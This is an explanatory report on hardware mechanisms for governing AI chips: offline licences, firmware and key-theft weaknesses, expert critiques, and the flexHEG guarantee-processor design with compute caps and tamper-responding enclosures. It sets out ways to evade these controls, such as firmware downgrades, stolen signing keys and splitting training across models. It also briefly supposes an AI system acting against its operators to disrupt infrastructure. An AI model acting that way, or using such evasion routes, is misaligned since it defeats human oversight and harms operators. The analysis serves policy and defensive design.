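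Petrie did not say which body should approve customers, but he thought it should probably not be the chipmaker, which might approve doubtful ones to avoid bad publicity. If a regulator approved a company, it might sign four licences, numbered 41 to 44, which Nvidia's servers would deliver. Each licence is a small file containing the device number, the licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, 10^15 in Petrie's example. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in about 6.8 days.

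**Starting.** The chip completes secure boot, finds licence 41 in its memory and checks four things:

- The device number on the licence is 4817.
- The licence number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
- The allowance is reasonable, for example not negative.
- The signature matches the regulator's public key.

The chip records licence 41 as used before it adds the allowance to its meter. An owner who cuts the power between the two steps therefore loses the licence, rather than being able to use it again.

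The meter counts down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. The company has stored licence 42 in advance, so the chip can continue. If the power fails at the data centre two days into licence 42, the chip loses the remaining 70% of that allowance and starts again on licence 43, so the company will need its next batch of licences early.

If the company's renewal is late for an innocent reason, the chip uses up licence 44, signals that it has none left and stops computing. The chip is undamaged and resumes work once it receives licence 45. The interruption could still be expensive, because a training run spread over thousands of chips may have to stop and return to its last checkpoint when some of them drop out.

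Suppose the company secretly sells the chip to a barred buyer on the first day, with all four licences in its memory. The chip doesn't detect that it has moved, so it can run for another 27 days. The buyer can't reuse an old licence, because the chip has recorded its number, or use another chip's licence, because the device number would be wrong. Changing either number would invalidate the regulator's signature. If an inspector finds the chip missing, the regulator stops issuing licences for chip 4817, which halts when its fourth licence runs out.

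If nobody notices the sale, however, the company can keep the chip working by applying for new licences and passing them to the buyer. Offline licensing therefore depends on the regulator knowing who has each chip. Petrie recommended surprise inspections where possible. Location checks like those O'Gara and colleagues describe would provide further evidence.

Even four weeks can be enough for a large project. About 4,200 H100s, each with four of these licences, could complete the Chinchilla-280B run at full speed before the licences ran out. Shorter licences and smaller stores of them would reduce this risk. Petrie also suggested that, before issuing more licences, regulators ask for signed proof that a chip had used its previous ones.

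The chip may not have enough memory for short licences, though. The safest way to record used licences would be to burn spare fuses, like those that store the firmware version, and Petrie thought a chip might have only tens or hundreds of these. If each licence burned one fuse, a hundred fuses would last less than two years with weekly licences. Frequent restarts would use them up sooner, because every start needs a new licence. Petrie proposed larger licences, but then a diverted chip would run for longer and an honest owner would lose more in a power cut.

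He also proposed a version that needs no record of old licences. Each time it starts, the chip generates a request containing a random number, and the regulator signs the request. The random number prevents old licences from being reused, as it does for attestation reports, but the owner has to contact the regulator whenever the chip restarts.

### What the firmware could not withstand

Petrie accepted that a firmware licence would be vulnerable to physical attack. An owner might tamper with the wires that carry the cycle count, so that the meter stops while the chip keeps running. Comparing several clocks would make this harder, but a mismatch would have to carry a penalty, such as the loss of the remaining allowance, which would also fall on an honest owner with a faulty clock. An attacker might also find a way to run programs without triggering the licence check, or disable the part that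 halts the chip. Petrie could not specify a defence for that part because the defence would depend on how the manufacturer built it.

Following Kulp and colleagues, Petrie gave priority to attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. A laboratory might defeat one chip's protections with expensive equipment but be unable to do so reliably across a whole cluster. This is plausible, but neither Petrie nor anyone he cited had tested it on an AI chip with an operating licence. A 2025 design would embed an off-switch in the chip itself to make physical attacks harder.

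Firmware flaws are more dangerous because one discovery can work on every chip. Suppose version 6 of the firmware has a flaw that lets owners skip the licence check, and Nvidia repairs it in version 7. A smuggler whose chip still runs version 5 can install version 6 and never move to version 7. The chip accepts version 6 because the signature is genuine and the version is newer. Requiring version 7 for the next licence would not help, since the chip no longer needs licences. Petrie therefore wanted thorough testing by people independent of the chipmakers before every release, and rewards for researchers who reported flaws. Rohlf doubted this would be enough. He expected a hostile state to find and exploit any flaw, so the implementation would have to be "near perfect" to have long-term value.

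A stolen signing key would be just as damaging. With the regulator's key, an attacker could produce unlimited licences for any chip. Petrie suggested requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. This would not protect the manufacturer's firmware key, which an attacker could use to sign firmware that has no licence check. A dishonest employee could have the same effect by adding a back door.

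Chips that customers already had would be the hardest to update. Petrie suggested that governments make owners install the update where the law allowed. Elsewhere, owners who refused could lose their warranty, or the "presumption of approval" under which BIS normally grants their export licences. These penalties might persuade a cloud company that planned to buy more chips, but they would not affect someone with smuggled H100s, who had no warranty and no plans to apply to BIS for a licence.

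## What the expert workshops and critics of 2024 concluded

At a 2024 RAND workshop, people from the AI and chip industries, civil society and government assessed whether four mechanisms were technically and politically feasible. They found that narrow mechanisms are easier to build and that broad ones carry more risk of security failures and misuse.

### Narrow rules and broad ones

The two designs in RAND's January paper illustrate the difference. A fixed set enforces one rule, and an owner who defeats it gains little beyond a larger cluster. An operating licence can enforce almost any rule, because the issuer can set any condition for renewal. But someone has to run the approval system and guard the signing key, and whoever controls the key can also let a legitimate user's licences lapse.

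*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) covered a similar range. The survey had 19 authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. Its narrowest enforcement idea resembled the fixed set. A broader one was a renewable licence that, if it lapsed, could slow a chip instead of stopping it.

The broadest idea was multiparty control, in which a chip starts a large job only after several parties have cryptographically signed it. The signatories might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues compared this to the permissive action links on nuclear weapons. They noted that it could prevent one reckless developer from acting alone, but would give everyone with a veto enormous power over technical progress. The signatories would also need enough information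 about a training run to judge it, which a developer might not want to share.

Sastry and colleagues called all such enforcement "highly speculative" and thought remote shutdown might be justified only if the expected harm from AI was extremely high. They did not all agree on which ideas were desirable.

The RAND workshop also considered attaching mechanisms to international chip sales. Vipra, a fellow at a Brazilian law school's technology centre, points out in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* that the most advanced AI chips all depend on American technology at some stage, so Washington could impose a mechanism on most of the world by making it a condition of export. Vipra considers this a reason to oppose the mechanisms. The approach also has a practical drawback, because smugglers would look for chips sold inside the United States if only exported chips carried the mechanism.

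### The researchers' workshop in August

In August 2024, specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy met for a workshop that O'Gara and colleagues later wrote up. They considered reports on training runs, proof of which chips are connected, location checks and offline licences. The first three mainly let outsiders see where chips are and how they are being used. The participants reserved offline licences for less trusted actors, or for a future in which the risks from AI warranted them.

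One option they discussed was to encrypt the traffic between chips, so that only chips with the right keys could take part in a cluster. The keys would show which chips were working together and could limit the size of the cluster if a law required it. Encryption would also protect the model's weights and training data from thieves, and few of the other proposals would benefit an honest owner so directly.

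O'Gara and colleagues argued for starting research immediately, though they did not claim to know which mechanisms governments should use. They reasoned that changes to AI hardware take a long time to reach commercial production, so a government that waited for an emergency would have nothing ready. CNAS had made a similar case for installing security features and leaving them unused. Critics of the mechanisms object to installing dormant features because any later government could also use them to restrict chips.

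The written report lists tampering, privacy, cost and lead time among the open problems. Ten people from universities, RAND and two nonprofits wrote it. None listed a chipmaker as an affiliation, so the report could not supply the figures the Semiconductor Industry Association had left out of its reply to BIS.

### Digital rights management

Rohlf published his critique on 7 April 2024, in response to the CNAS and RAND papers. He thought the proposed mechanisms resembled digital rights management (DRM) in their design, enforcement and implementation. He also doubted their premise that larger models are more dangerous, which he thought people largely assumed and almost never supported with data. Most of his argument, though, concerns engineering and doesn't depend on whether he is right about the danger.

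A designer can put the mechanism in three places, and Rohlf found a problem with each:

- **On the chip itself.** This makes physical attacks harder, but it uses silicon that could have held more computing cores, and the maker cannot easily change it later.
- **In a separate processor on the circuit board.** This processor could have tamper seals and erase its own secrets, but a state that buys many boards can practise on them.
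- **In firmware.** This is much cheaper and more flexible, but an attacker can extract the code and search it for errors. A state might also steal the source code from its developers, or plant a flaw in it.

He proposed judging the result by whether defeating a thousand chips would cost an attacker about a thousand times as much as defeating one. If extracting the secret from each H100 cost $50,000 in labour and equipment, unlocking the 3,819 chips needed for Shavit's 30-day example run would cost about $190 million. But if all the chips shared a firmware flaw, the attacker would pay to find it only once. Rohlf thought a key derived from physical irregularities unique to each chip could make the cost rise more nearly in proportion to the number of chips.

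CNAS had cited the iPhone's Secure Enclave as an encouraging example. Rohlf replied that attackers would invest much more in defeating an export control regime, because doing so is worth far more than breaking into an iPhone. This is a good reason not to infer much from the iPhone's record, but it does not show that a mechanism must fail, because an attack can be possible and still cost more than the chips are worth.

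A few months after Rohlf's critique, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed adding mechanisms to AI accelerators in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The mechanisms would be open to audit and were meant to withstand tampering by a state. Setting this more demanding goal did not test whether the mechanisms could meet it. Two years after Rohlf had asked for near-perfect implementation, Ansari (2026) still found the mechanisms in policy proposals "largely unexamined from an engineering perspective" in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

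Rohlf also argued that the mechanisms would give no protection unless every GPU fast enough to fall under the export controls had one, because an adversary would buy the others. That overstates the problem, since older chips wear out and fall behind, and a buyer who needs thousands of them has to find and pay for a shrinking supply. But he was right that a mechanism's protection is limited by how many of the relevant chips have it. He noted that China had signalled plans to start at least 18 semiconductor projects in 2024, and no American rule could put a mechanism in the chips they produced.

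Vipra objects to DRM because the seller keeps control after the sale, and customers can have trouble moving to a competitor. A licence on an AI chip would similarly let a chipmaker or the US government decide what a company or university could train. Vipra worries that this would hurt new competitors in a market that a few firms already dominate.

Some supporters of the mechanisms present the same power as an incentive for chipmakers. Customers have bought Nvidia's gaming processors in bulk and connected them for AI training, in breach of its terms of service. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that companies might want to detect this and keep each product to its intended market. Sastry and colleagues note that a producer could enforce its own terms automatically. Neither group says how to stop a dominant firm from writing terms that exclude its rivals, so neither answers Vipra's point about competition.

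### A new way to attack data centres

Sastry and colleagues warned that criminals, or even an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, might use a mechanism that remotely shuts down AI chips to disrupt computing infrastructure. The losses could be large, and people could be hurt if, for example, a hospital lost an AI service it depended on.

How serious this is depends on the design. If chips use offline licences, an attacker who takes over the licensing server can refuse renewals, but the chips will keep running until their stored licences expire (four weeks in the example of chip 4817), so operators would have time to notice and respond. The danger is greater if the attacker steals the firmware signing key, because a malicious update could disable chips much faster.

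Shorter licences make this problem worse, because they leave honest owners less time to recover from an attack on the licensing system. Petrie's suggestion that several regulators sign each licence makes forgery harder but does not protect against an attack that stops licences from being issued. An attacker might then need to block only enough regulators to prevent a two-thirds majority.

Location checks avoid much of this risk if the chip only reports its location and never shuts itself down. Lawmakers took this approach in the Chip Security Act. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that the draft bill avoided language suggesting mandatory kill switches, and that it prohibited features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. This criticism had the clearest counterpart in later legislation of any made in 2024, but industry still opposed the bill.

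### Commercial secrets

AI developers have become more secretive about how they train their models. Sastry and colleagues noted that only a small group inside the company knows some of the details a regulator might request. Even the total computation used in training can help a competitor or a rival country estimate what it would cost to build an equivalent model. Cloud companies are reluctant to disclose the location and capacity of their large data centres. A leak could also spread dangerous capabilities, which would defeat one of the purposes of collecting the information.

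The usual reply is to collect less information. Sastry and colleagues hoped for hardware that would check a computation against a rule and send the regulator a single bit, meaning yes or no. They compared this to the "information barriers" that let inspectors confirm a nuclear warhead is what its owner declared without learning how it works.

In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple argue for new hardware mainly on privacy grounds. They say that with today's technology, governments must either forgo oversight and risk misuse, or oversee AI so intrusively that they sacrifice privacy. They argue that trustworthy verification in hardware would remove the need to choose.

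This reply is convincing for rules that a machine can evaluate, such as a limit on total computation. It is less convincing for multiparty control, because an auditor cannot judge the risk of a planned training run from one bit. Sastry and colleagues suggested zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a claim without revealing the information behind it, but said this needed more research. Location checks have a different problem, because they reveal the chip's location, which is among the things cloud companies want to keep confidential.

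### Abuse by governments

Vipra fears "function creep", the spread of a technology beyond the purpose that justified it. Police may introduce facial recognition to find missing children, for example, and end up using it for mass surveillance. Governments could monitor dangerous training runs at first and later shut down any computing they found inconvenient, including ordinary business activity that competed with a favoured company.

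Sastry and colleagues took the risk seriously too. They wrote that control over computing could "prop up the powerful" and entrench authoritarian regimes, and they proposed safeguards:

- Leave out consumer hardware and chips that are not for AI.
- Use technology that reveals as little as possible.
- Restrict these controls to harms so large that punishment afterwards would be inadequate.
- Review the list of controlled technologies and the thresholds at least once a year.
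- Write limits on the regulator's powers into law, with judicial review, internal inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and public reports.

The first safeguard is the easiest to apply at present. Sastry and colleagues estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of even the high-end chips produced in 2022. They also argued that only a large company could afford a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, because renting the chips would cost at least $100 million. Their own assumptions, with H100s running at 30% of full speed and rented at $5.60 an hour each, imply a cost of about $520 million. The $100 million figure matches a run the size of GPT-4's, which they put at 2 × 10^25 operations.

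The margin will shrink, however, because the same computation gets cheaper as chips improve, and a fixed threshold will gradually apply to smaller firms. Raising the threshold would help them but would also exempt larger runs. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledged that developers might one day link gaming processors into useful clusters, which an exemption for consumer hardware would leave uncovered. They thought governments might then have to rely more on other kinds of regulation. A government could instead extend the mechanisms to gaming processors, and Vipra expects that kind of expansion.

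The legal safeguards mainly protect people inside the country that controls the mechanism. A company in Brazil that lost its licence because of a decision in Washington might get little help from an American inspector general. The Chip Security Act's due process requirement raises the same concern, because the chips it covers are exported.

Vipra also disputed CNAS's suggestion that the mechanisms could help rival countries reach agreements. If the United States imposed the hardware on everyone else, Vipra argued, other countries could not verify that it wasn't making unmonitored chips for itself or keeping a secret back door. Vipra cited international relations research to argue that trust has to exist before an agreement and does not result from one.

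An open design would let foreign experts look for a back door, though they would still need evidence that the chips they received matched the published design. It would not show them how many chips without the mechanism the United States has kept. To learn that, they would need something like the chip factory monitoring Shavit proposed, which the United States would have to accept at its own plants and in allied countries. Proposals that rely on export conditions alone do not provide such monitoring.

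### Sales lost to foreign chipmakers

Vipra also thinks hardware controls may be self-defeating. If AI is as valuable as supporters of the controls believe, a country denied free use of American chips has a strong reason to build its own. India, China and the EU were already supporting RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor understands, partly to depend less on foreign suppliers. Once buyers had alternatives, Vipra argues, the controls would no longer restrain them, but governments and companies would keep their new powers over everyone else. Sastry and colleagues agree that restrictions encourage a separate supply chain, but expect building one to be "incredibly challenging".

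Supporters reply that the mechanisms could keep export controls from spreading to more countries. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of chips reaching China through a third country. The US government might respond by restricting sales to that country too. If it could locate the chips and deactivate those in China, it could let companies keep selling to other buyers in the third country. CNAS developed this idea into a proposal for conditional export licensing in December 2024.

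A chip with a mechanism will probably sell worse than the same chip without one, but better than a chip that the maker may not export at all. Most of Vipra's evidence concerns China's reaction to the existing export controls, which restricted the chips outright. It is therefore better evidence of how strongly a country may respond to losing access than of how customers would respond to a chip they could buy but not fully control. Neither side estimated how many sales a mechanism would lose or save.

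### Models that need few chips

Even a mechanism that met all these objections could miss some dangerous systems. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structures of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of the figure Sastry and colleagues gave for models like GPT-4. They also cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. A limit on large clusters would not have affected either project. Developers also need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, because training methods keep improving.

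Sastry and colleagues replied that the most capable models would probably keep needing the most computation, as long as larger training runs kept producing better results. Controls on chips could then delay the spread of a dangerous ability after the leading developers had reached it. They wanted society to use the delay to prepare, for example by using the most powerful models to develop defences. This aim is more modest than preventing anyone from ever building a dangerous model, and the mechanisms would have to work only until the defences were ready.

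## Flexible guarantees: from memo to engineering

David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), proposed putting a small secured computer next to each AI chip to check the chip's work against agreed rules, which governments could rewrite as AI changed. The hardware would then control the chip's use, whereas an operating licence leaves that decision to whoever issues the licence. The concept became known as a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG.

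A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set two requirements. First, any workable way to bypass the check, even through highly sophisticated tampering, must permanently ruin the device. Second, rule-makers must have as much freedom as possible to change the rules without changing the hardware. The checking processor therefore has to be a general-purpose computer with access to many kinds of information about the code it checks.

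The first requirement was strict because punishment might come too late if breaking a rule led to a catastrophe. The second was included because nobody could predict which rules AI would need. The second makes the first harder to meet, because a processor that accepts new programs gives an attacker more options than a circuit that enforces one fixed rule.

On 23 August 2024, James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and Dalrymple published an interim report with a possible design. ARIA then commissioned a longer study in three parts, dated April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gave an overview, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covered the engineering, and the third part covered international agreements.

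### A processor beside the chip

In the basic design, each AI chip and its memory share a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through this processor, or through a buffer it can read, an arrangement called an interlock. The processor can encrypt outgoing data, sign statements about the chip's work and hold back instructions it has not approved.

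How much the processor can find out depends on how trustworthy the chip is. Ideally it would have access to the chip's instructions, memory and usage counters. But chip designs are secret and complicated, so a suspicious government may not trust the chip's data. Petrie and colleagues thought the processor could at least rely on its own clock and on the traffic passing through it.

Petrie and Aarne added that the processor could repeat a sample of the chip's calculations. Nvidia's Blackwell chip divides its work among 192 similar units, so the processor would need about 1/192 of the chip's computing power to check one unit's work. The processor could also measure the chip's electricity use, which is hard to fake without altering the hardware.

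A separate guarantee processor is easier to audit than an entire AI chip. It can be small and simple, and its design can be public without exposing the chipmaker's trade secrets. Governments could compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen processors. They could also fit three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority when the three disagree.

With this separation, however, someone who intercepted AI chips before assembly would have unrestricted chips. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues suggested pairing each chip cryptographically with one guarantee processor, so that the chip would not run without it.

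### Capping a training run across a cluster

Suppose a group of governments caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP. A developer has 3,819 H100s with guarantee processors and wants to train Shavit's Chinchilla-280B model, which takes 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Each chip performs only a long series of ordinary multiplications, so the processors have to combine their data to measure the whole run.

To form a cluster, the developer first declares which chips will send data to which others. In the procedure Petrie and Aarne describe, each guarantee processor then looks up the public keys of the chips it will send data to. It generates a random session key, encrypts it so that only those chips can read it, and sends it to them. The chips then encrypt their traffic with the session key, so a chip outside the declared cluster cannot join.

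Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. But an attacker who breaks into one device could then read, and perhaps forge, any message from the chips that send to it.

**Counting.** The run starts from random weights, with a count of zero. The guarantee processor might itself write these weights into memory, which would stop the developer from passing off a partly trained model as a new one. Each time a chip produces an intermediate result, its guarantee processor attaches a signed "receipt" for the computation used to produce it. If the run has 50,000 steps, each chip performs about 5.2 × 10^16 FLOP per step.

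Each receipt has to record where the computation came from as well as how much there was, because the processors would count shared work twice if they added up all the receipts. Suppose two chips start from the same weights, which took 10^24 FLOP to produce, and each does another 10^20 FLOP of work. The correct total is 10^24 plus 2 × 10^20 FLOP, but adding the two complete histories would give slightly over 2 × 10^24.

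**Enforcing the cap.** After 30 days at full speed, the count reaches 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer continues training, the cluster uses up the remaining 10^23 FLOP in a little over seven hours, and the guarantee processors then block the operation that would merge the next set of results. The chips are unharmed and can begin a different run. Governments could give a trusted developer a licence with a higher limit.

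If the processors enforce the cap, nobody outside has to learn anything about the run. If the governments only want proof, the processors can reduce all the receipts to one signed statement that the run used less than 10^25 FLOP, without revealing the exact figure.

The developer could also submit a description of the whole computation before starting. The processors would check this plan against the cap and then make sure that the chips followed the plan.

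There are several ways around a cap like this, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledged some of them in 2024:

- **Hidden work in the data.** A developer could do part of the computation elsewhere and bring in the results as training data. The suggested remedy is a verifiable record of the data, so that inspectors can look for this.
- **Several models acting as one.** Two networks could each take 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, with a simple program sending each question to whichever handles it better. Together they exceed the cap, but they exchange so little data that the processors would not easily recognise them as one system. Petrie and colleagues expected smaller separate networks to perform worse than one large one, and suggested allowing for this when setting the cap.
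- **Training that continues elsewhere.** A developer could move the finished weights to unguarded chips and train them further. The processors could prevent this by releasing the weights only in a form that other guarded chips can decrypt.

If a treaty did allow weights to leave, Petrie and colleagues thought it somewhat unlikely that developers could improve a model more than a tenfold increase in computing would. They therefore suggested setting the limit for exported models conservatively. The tenfold figure is an informed guess, and a margin of that size would lower a 10^25 limit to 10^24.

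Encryption would also use some of the chip's computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimated that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links, at 900 gigabytes a second, would take about 3% of it. Encrypting traffic to the chip's memory as well would take about another 11%, while encrypting only the slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5%. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated circuits might do the encryption more efficiently.

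### Building the enclosure

None of this works if the owner can open the box and disconnect the guarantee processor. Existing tamper-responding enclosures mostly protect small processors, whereas one for Nvidia's B200 would have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat.

Petrie and colleagues calculated how hot a chip would get if its heat had to pass through a solid copper wall. A 700-watt chip with an area of 820 square millimetres, behind 2 centimetres of copper, would be about 42°C hotter than the wall's outer surface. If that surface were at 20°C, the chip would run at about 62°C. A thick wall might therefore be feasible at that power, but the calculation leaves out the other parts of a cooling system.

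Another option is to circulate liquid inside the sealed box and pass the heat to a second circuit at its edge. For air cooling, the designers considered a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. A radio inside the box would detect changes in the foam's shape. Researchers had tested this kind of radio sensing only with metal probes, so it was unclear whether it would detect a plastic one.

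The enclosure can surround a single chip or a whole server rack. A rack-sized box is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around delicate parts. But AI chips fail fairly often, and for security the box should not be opened to replace them. Petrie and Aarne suggested including spare chips, which would be easier in Nvidia's 72-chip racks than in Google's systems, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others. An attacker who breaks into a large box also gets access to many chips at once.

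If the sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure has to disable the chip before the attacker can disable the sensors. One method uses antifuses, tiny connections that start open and close permanently under high voltage. Designers would spread thousands or millions of them through the chip, so that closing them would disable its arithmetic circuits. This requires a new chip design, but capacitors that burn out critical components with a voltage surge could be added to an existing design.

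The sensors need power even when the chip is off, including in transit. The memo's options included batteries and supplying electricity during shipping, as carriers do for refrigerated goods. It also raised the idea of a device that destroys itself when it loses all power. This would defeat an attacker who waited for the battery to run down, but an honest owner whose battery died would also lose the chip.

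A hacker who could remotely trigger the chips' self-destruct mechanism could ruin a data centre. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose keeping this tamper response completely separate from the guarantee processor, with no way to trigger it remotely. This partly addresses Sastry and colleagues' warning about attacks on computing infrastructure, but an attacker might still stop the chips by interfering with their rule updates.

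The tamper resistance remains unproven. The highest level of FIPS 140, a US government security standard, covers enclosures that respond to physical attack. IBM and Private Machines sold devices certified at that level. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues were unsure whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could.

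Today's enclosures therefore probably don't meet the memo's first requirement. They might still make unlocking chips in large numbers too expensive, but Petrie and Aarne could not estimate the cost of each break-in.

They had a better answer for agreements that allow inspections. Tamper-evident seals and continuous video might be enough in that case, as they often are for nuclear material, and many data centres already have the cameras. Some older seals can be defeated, but it would be difficult to do this to a large share of a data centre's machines without anyone noticing.

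### Who may change the rules

A flexHEG accepts new rules as firmware updates. Petrie and colleagues proposed that the guarantee processor accept an update only if k of n authorised parties have signed it, so that no government could impose new rules alone. If five of seven states had to sign, for example, no four could change the rules.

Owners might ignore an update they disliked. The processor could therefore require a new licence about every three months, and each licence would state the oldest firmware version the processor may run. A shorter interval would bring new rules into force sooner but would give operators more work.

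If each compulsory renewal also needs signatures from five of the seven states, any three states can stop every chip by refusing to sign. A quorum gives better protection than a single key-holder, but five states could still remove the other two, because an update can change the list of signatories and the threshold.

The 2024 answer to such abuse was a permanently approved set of basic rules that a chip could always return to. They might limit only cluster size. A small company could then keep using its chips even if it rejected every later rule, or if the signatories stopped cooperating. Petrie and colleagues likened this to a bill of rights. But because the basic rules are permanently approved, nobody could reliably make owners install a correction if someone found a loophole in them.

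Dalrymple had originally wanted the rules to also restrict future rules, so that no later government could add secret reporting or a backdoor. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions most likely could not do this. Engineers would have to define "backdoor", "kill switch" and "phoning home" in a formal language, then write unchangeable firmware that enforced the definitions without error. Even if they succeeded, the parties in control might not agree to limit their own power.

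A safer option is to leave out enforcement. The guarantee processor would prove claims about a chip's work when the owner asked, but could not stop the chip or force an update on it. Petrie and colleagues argued that this would give governments no new coercive power. But a government can order an owner to provide proof, and such orders become easier to issue when owners can produce reliable proof with little effort. Petrie and colleagues had conceded in 2024 that flexHEGs could make mass surveillance more efficient.

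They also described a middle option, in which owners lock their own chips to a rule for a fixed period and prove to others that they have done so. Two rival states could each lock a few chips, check that the other had done the same, and gradually lock the rest. Neither would have to accept an outside rule-maker or trust the other with everything at once.

Any state that makes its own chips could still leave an agreement by producing unguarded ones. Petrie and colleagues cited a simple game-theory model of when leaving would be worthwhile. The agreement is stable if three conditions hold:

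- Others detect a defector early enough that its chance of winning the resulting race is at most 75%.
- The parties expect at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from uncoordinated development.
- No party values winning at more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

A rough calculation gives a similar result. If defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, defecting is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. Near these thresholds, a small change in a government's beliefs could therefore reverse its decision.

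### Lower aims in 2025

The memo had promised checks so reliable and private that chip registries, location checks and human inspections would be unnecessary. In an appendix to the 2025 study, Petrie and colleagues judged this vision probably infeasible, both technically and politically, at least for the first versions.

One reason was that a chip cannot recognise many of the things that matter. A model searching for flaws in software performs the same computation whether its user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. Researchers also could not define many aspects of AI safety precisely enough for a processor to check them automatically when its owner is trying to deceive it. Officials would therefore need some information from outside the chip, which would weaken privacy.

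The other main reason was that the original vision required the enclosure, the checks and the update process to be practically flawless. Petrie and colleagues thought nobody could justify that much confidence in a technology without long experience of using it. Early flexHEGs would probably need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a register showing who had each device and where. This brought back two of the main parts of Shavit's 2023 scheme.

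They also broadened the definition of a flexHEG to include devices that only verified claims, without enforcing any rules. They listed inspections, whistleblower rewards and ordinary intelligence work as useful additions, and said that these might make flexHEGs unnecessary if rival states trusted one another enough.

Petrie and colleagues nevertheless expected the technology to start with commercial security and export controls. Customers were already paying for hardware that protected their models and data, and the AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 required strong security in some foreign data centres that would run controlled models. The researchers imagined companies meeting such demands with early, less secure devices. Governments might then require better versions for some exports, and finally open the design to international scrutiny if they wanted a treaty.

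Export enforcement was therefore a step towards the treaty in the flexHEG plan, which makes it harder to treat the two purposes as opposed. But if American export rules shape the first devices, a rival government may refuse to trust their successors. Petrie and colleagues accepted that the early system would not be fully trustworthy. They proposed sharing its design and code, taking sample devices apart, and replacing the design with an internationally approved one.

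### Money, prototypes and deadlines

The memo set a goal of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. It rated the components' maturity on the standard nine-point technology readiness scale, with a colour code running from level 2 (an idea with a possible use) to level 6 (a prototype demonstrated in a relevant setting). The target for all of them was level 7 or above.

In the second half of 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for work on large-scale risks, held a round for flexHEG research. Its *Application Announcement* (2024) called for projects that would show the mechanisms were feasible and develop the technology further. The fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists the donors as Jaan Tallinn, Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute, which had urged BIS in February 2024 to support hardware mechanisms.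 The institute's *2024 Grants* page confirms that it took part.

The reference site Longterm Wiki lists some of the awards. Two went to a company called Earendil, one of $778,000 (*General support of Security Layers Project*) and one of $564,000 (*General support of Standards Infrastructure Project*). It also records a $500,000 grant from Tallinn to Saturn Data for flexHEG prototypes, made outside the round. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest the scale of the effort. The three grants total about $1.84 million, a small amount for developing hardware that is supposed to resist attack by a state.

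Another call for proposals, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, presented flexibility as something engineers could add over time. It gave Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, which miners had defeated, as an example of a rule that standard hardware security enforces.

When the interim report came out, a team was building a demonstration unit from off-the-shelf parts, with open designs and software. Each unit would cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor. Petrie and colleagues wanted something that other researchers could improve and people outside the field could look at. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements.

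In their list of what a guarantee processor could measure, Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that takes high-resolution readings of a chip's power use. They do not say there how accurately it distinguishes training from other work. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described flexHEGs as "conceptual". It recommended pursuing offline licensing and fixed sets in parallel, to reduce risk sooner and prepare for something stronger.

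As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a test of a complete flexHEG (chip, guarantee processor and enclosure) against skilled attackers. Until someone does, the figures for encryption and heat are useful mainly for ruling out unworkable designs.

Time was another difficulty. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies planned to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might keep using the same equipment afterwards. But they estimated that chipmakers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The full transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so even if every manufacturer had started in April 2025, chips with flexHEGs would not have replaced older ones until between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

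Petrie and Aarne therefore looked for parts of existing servers that could serve as a guarantee processor. The most promising was the network interface controller, which connects a chip to the rest of the data centre. It already handles much of the traffic between servers, can often encrypt that traffic, and can be set up to read the AI chip's memory. Amazon uses its own controllers as a security barrier between customers.

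This would be faster than redesigning the AI chip, but the controller does not carry the very fast traffic between chips in the same server. To monitor the work those chips do together, it would have to read their memory. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's protection for confidential data blocked outside devices from reading that memory, so Nvidia might have had to change the protection. Large cloud companies would also have to replace networking equipment they had designed for their own use.

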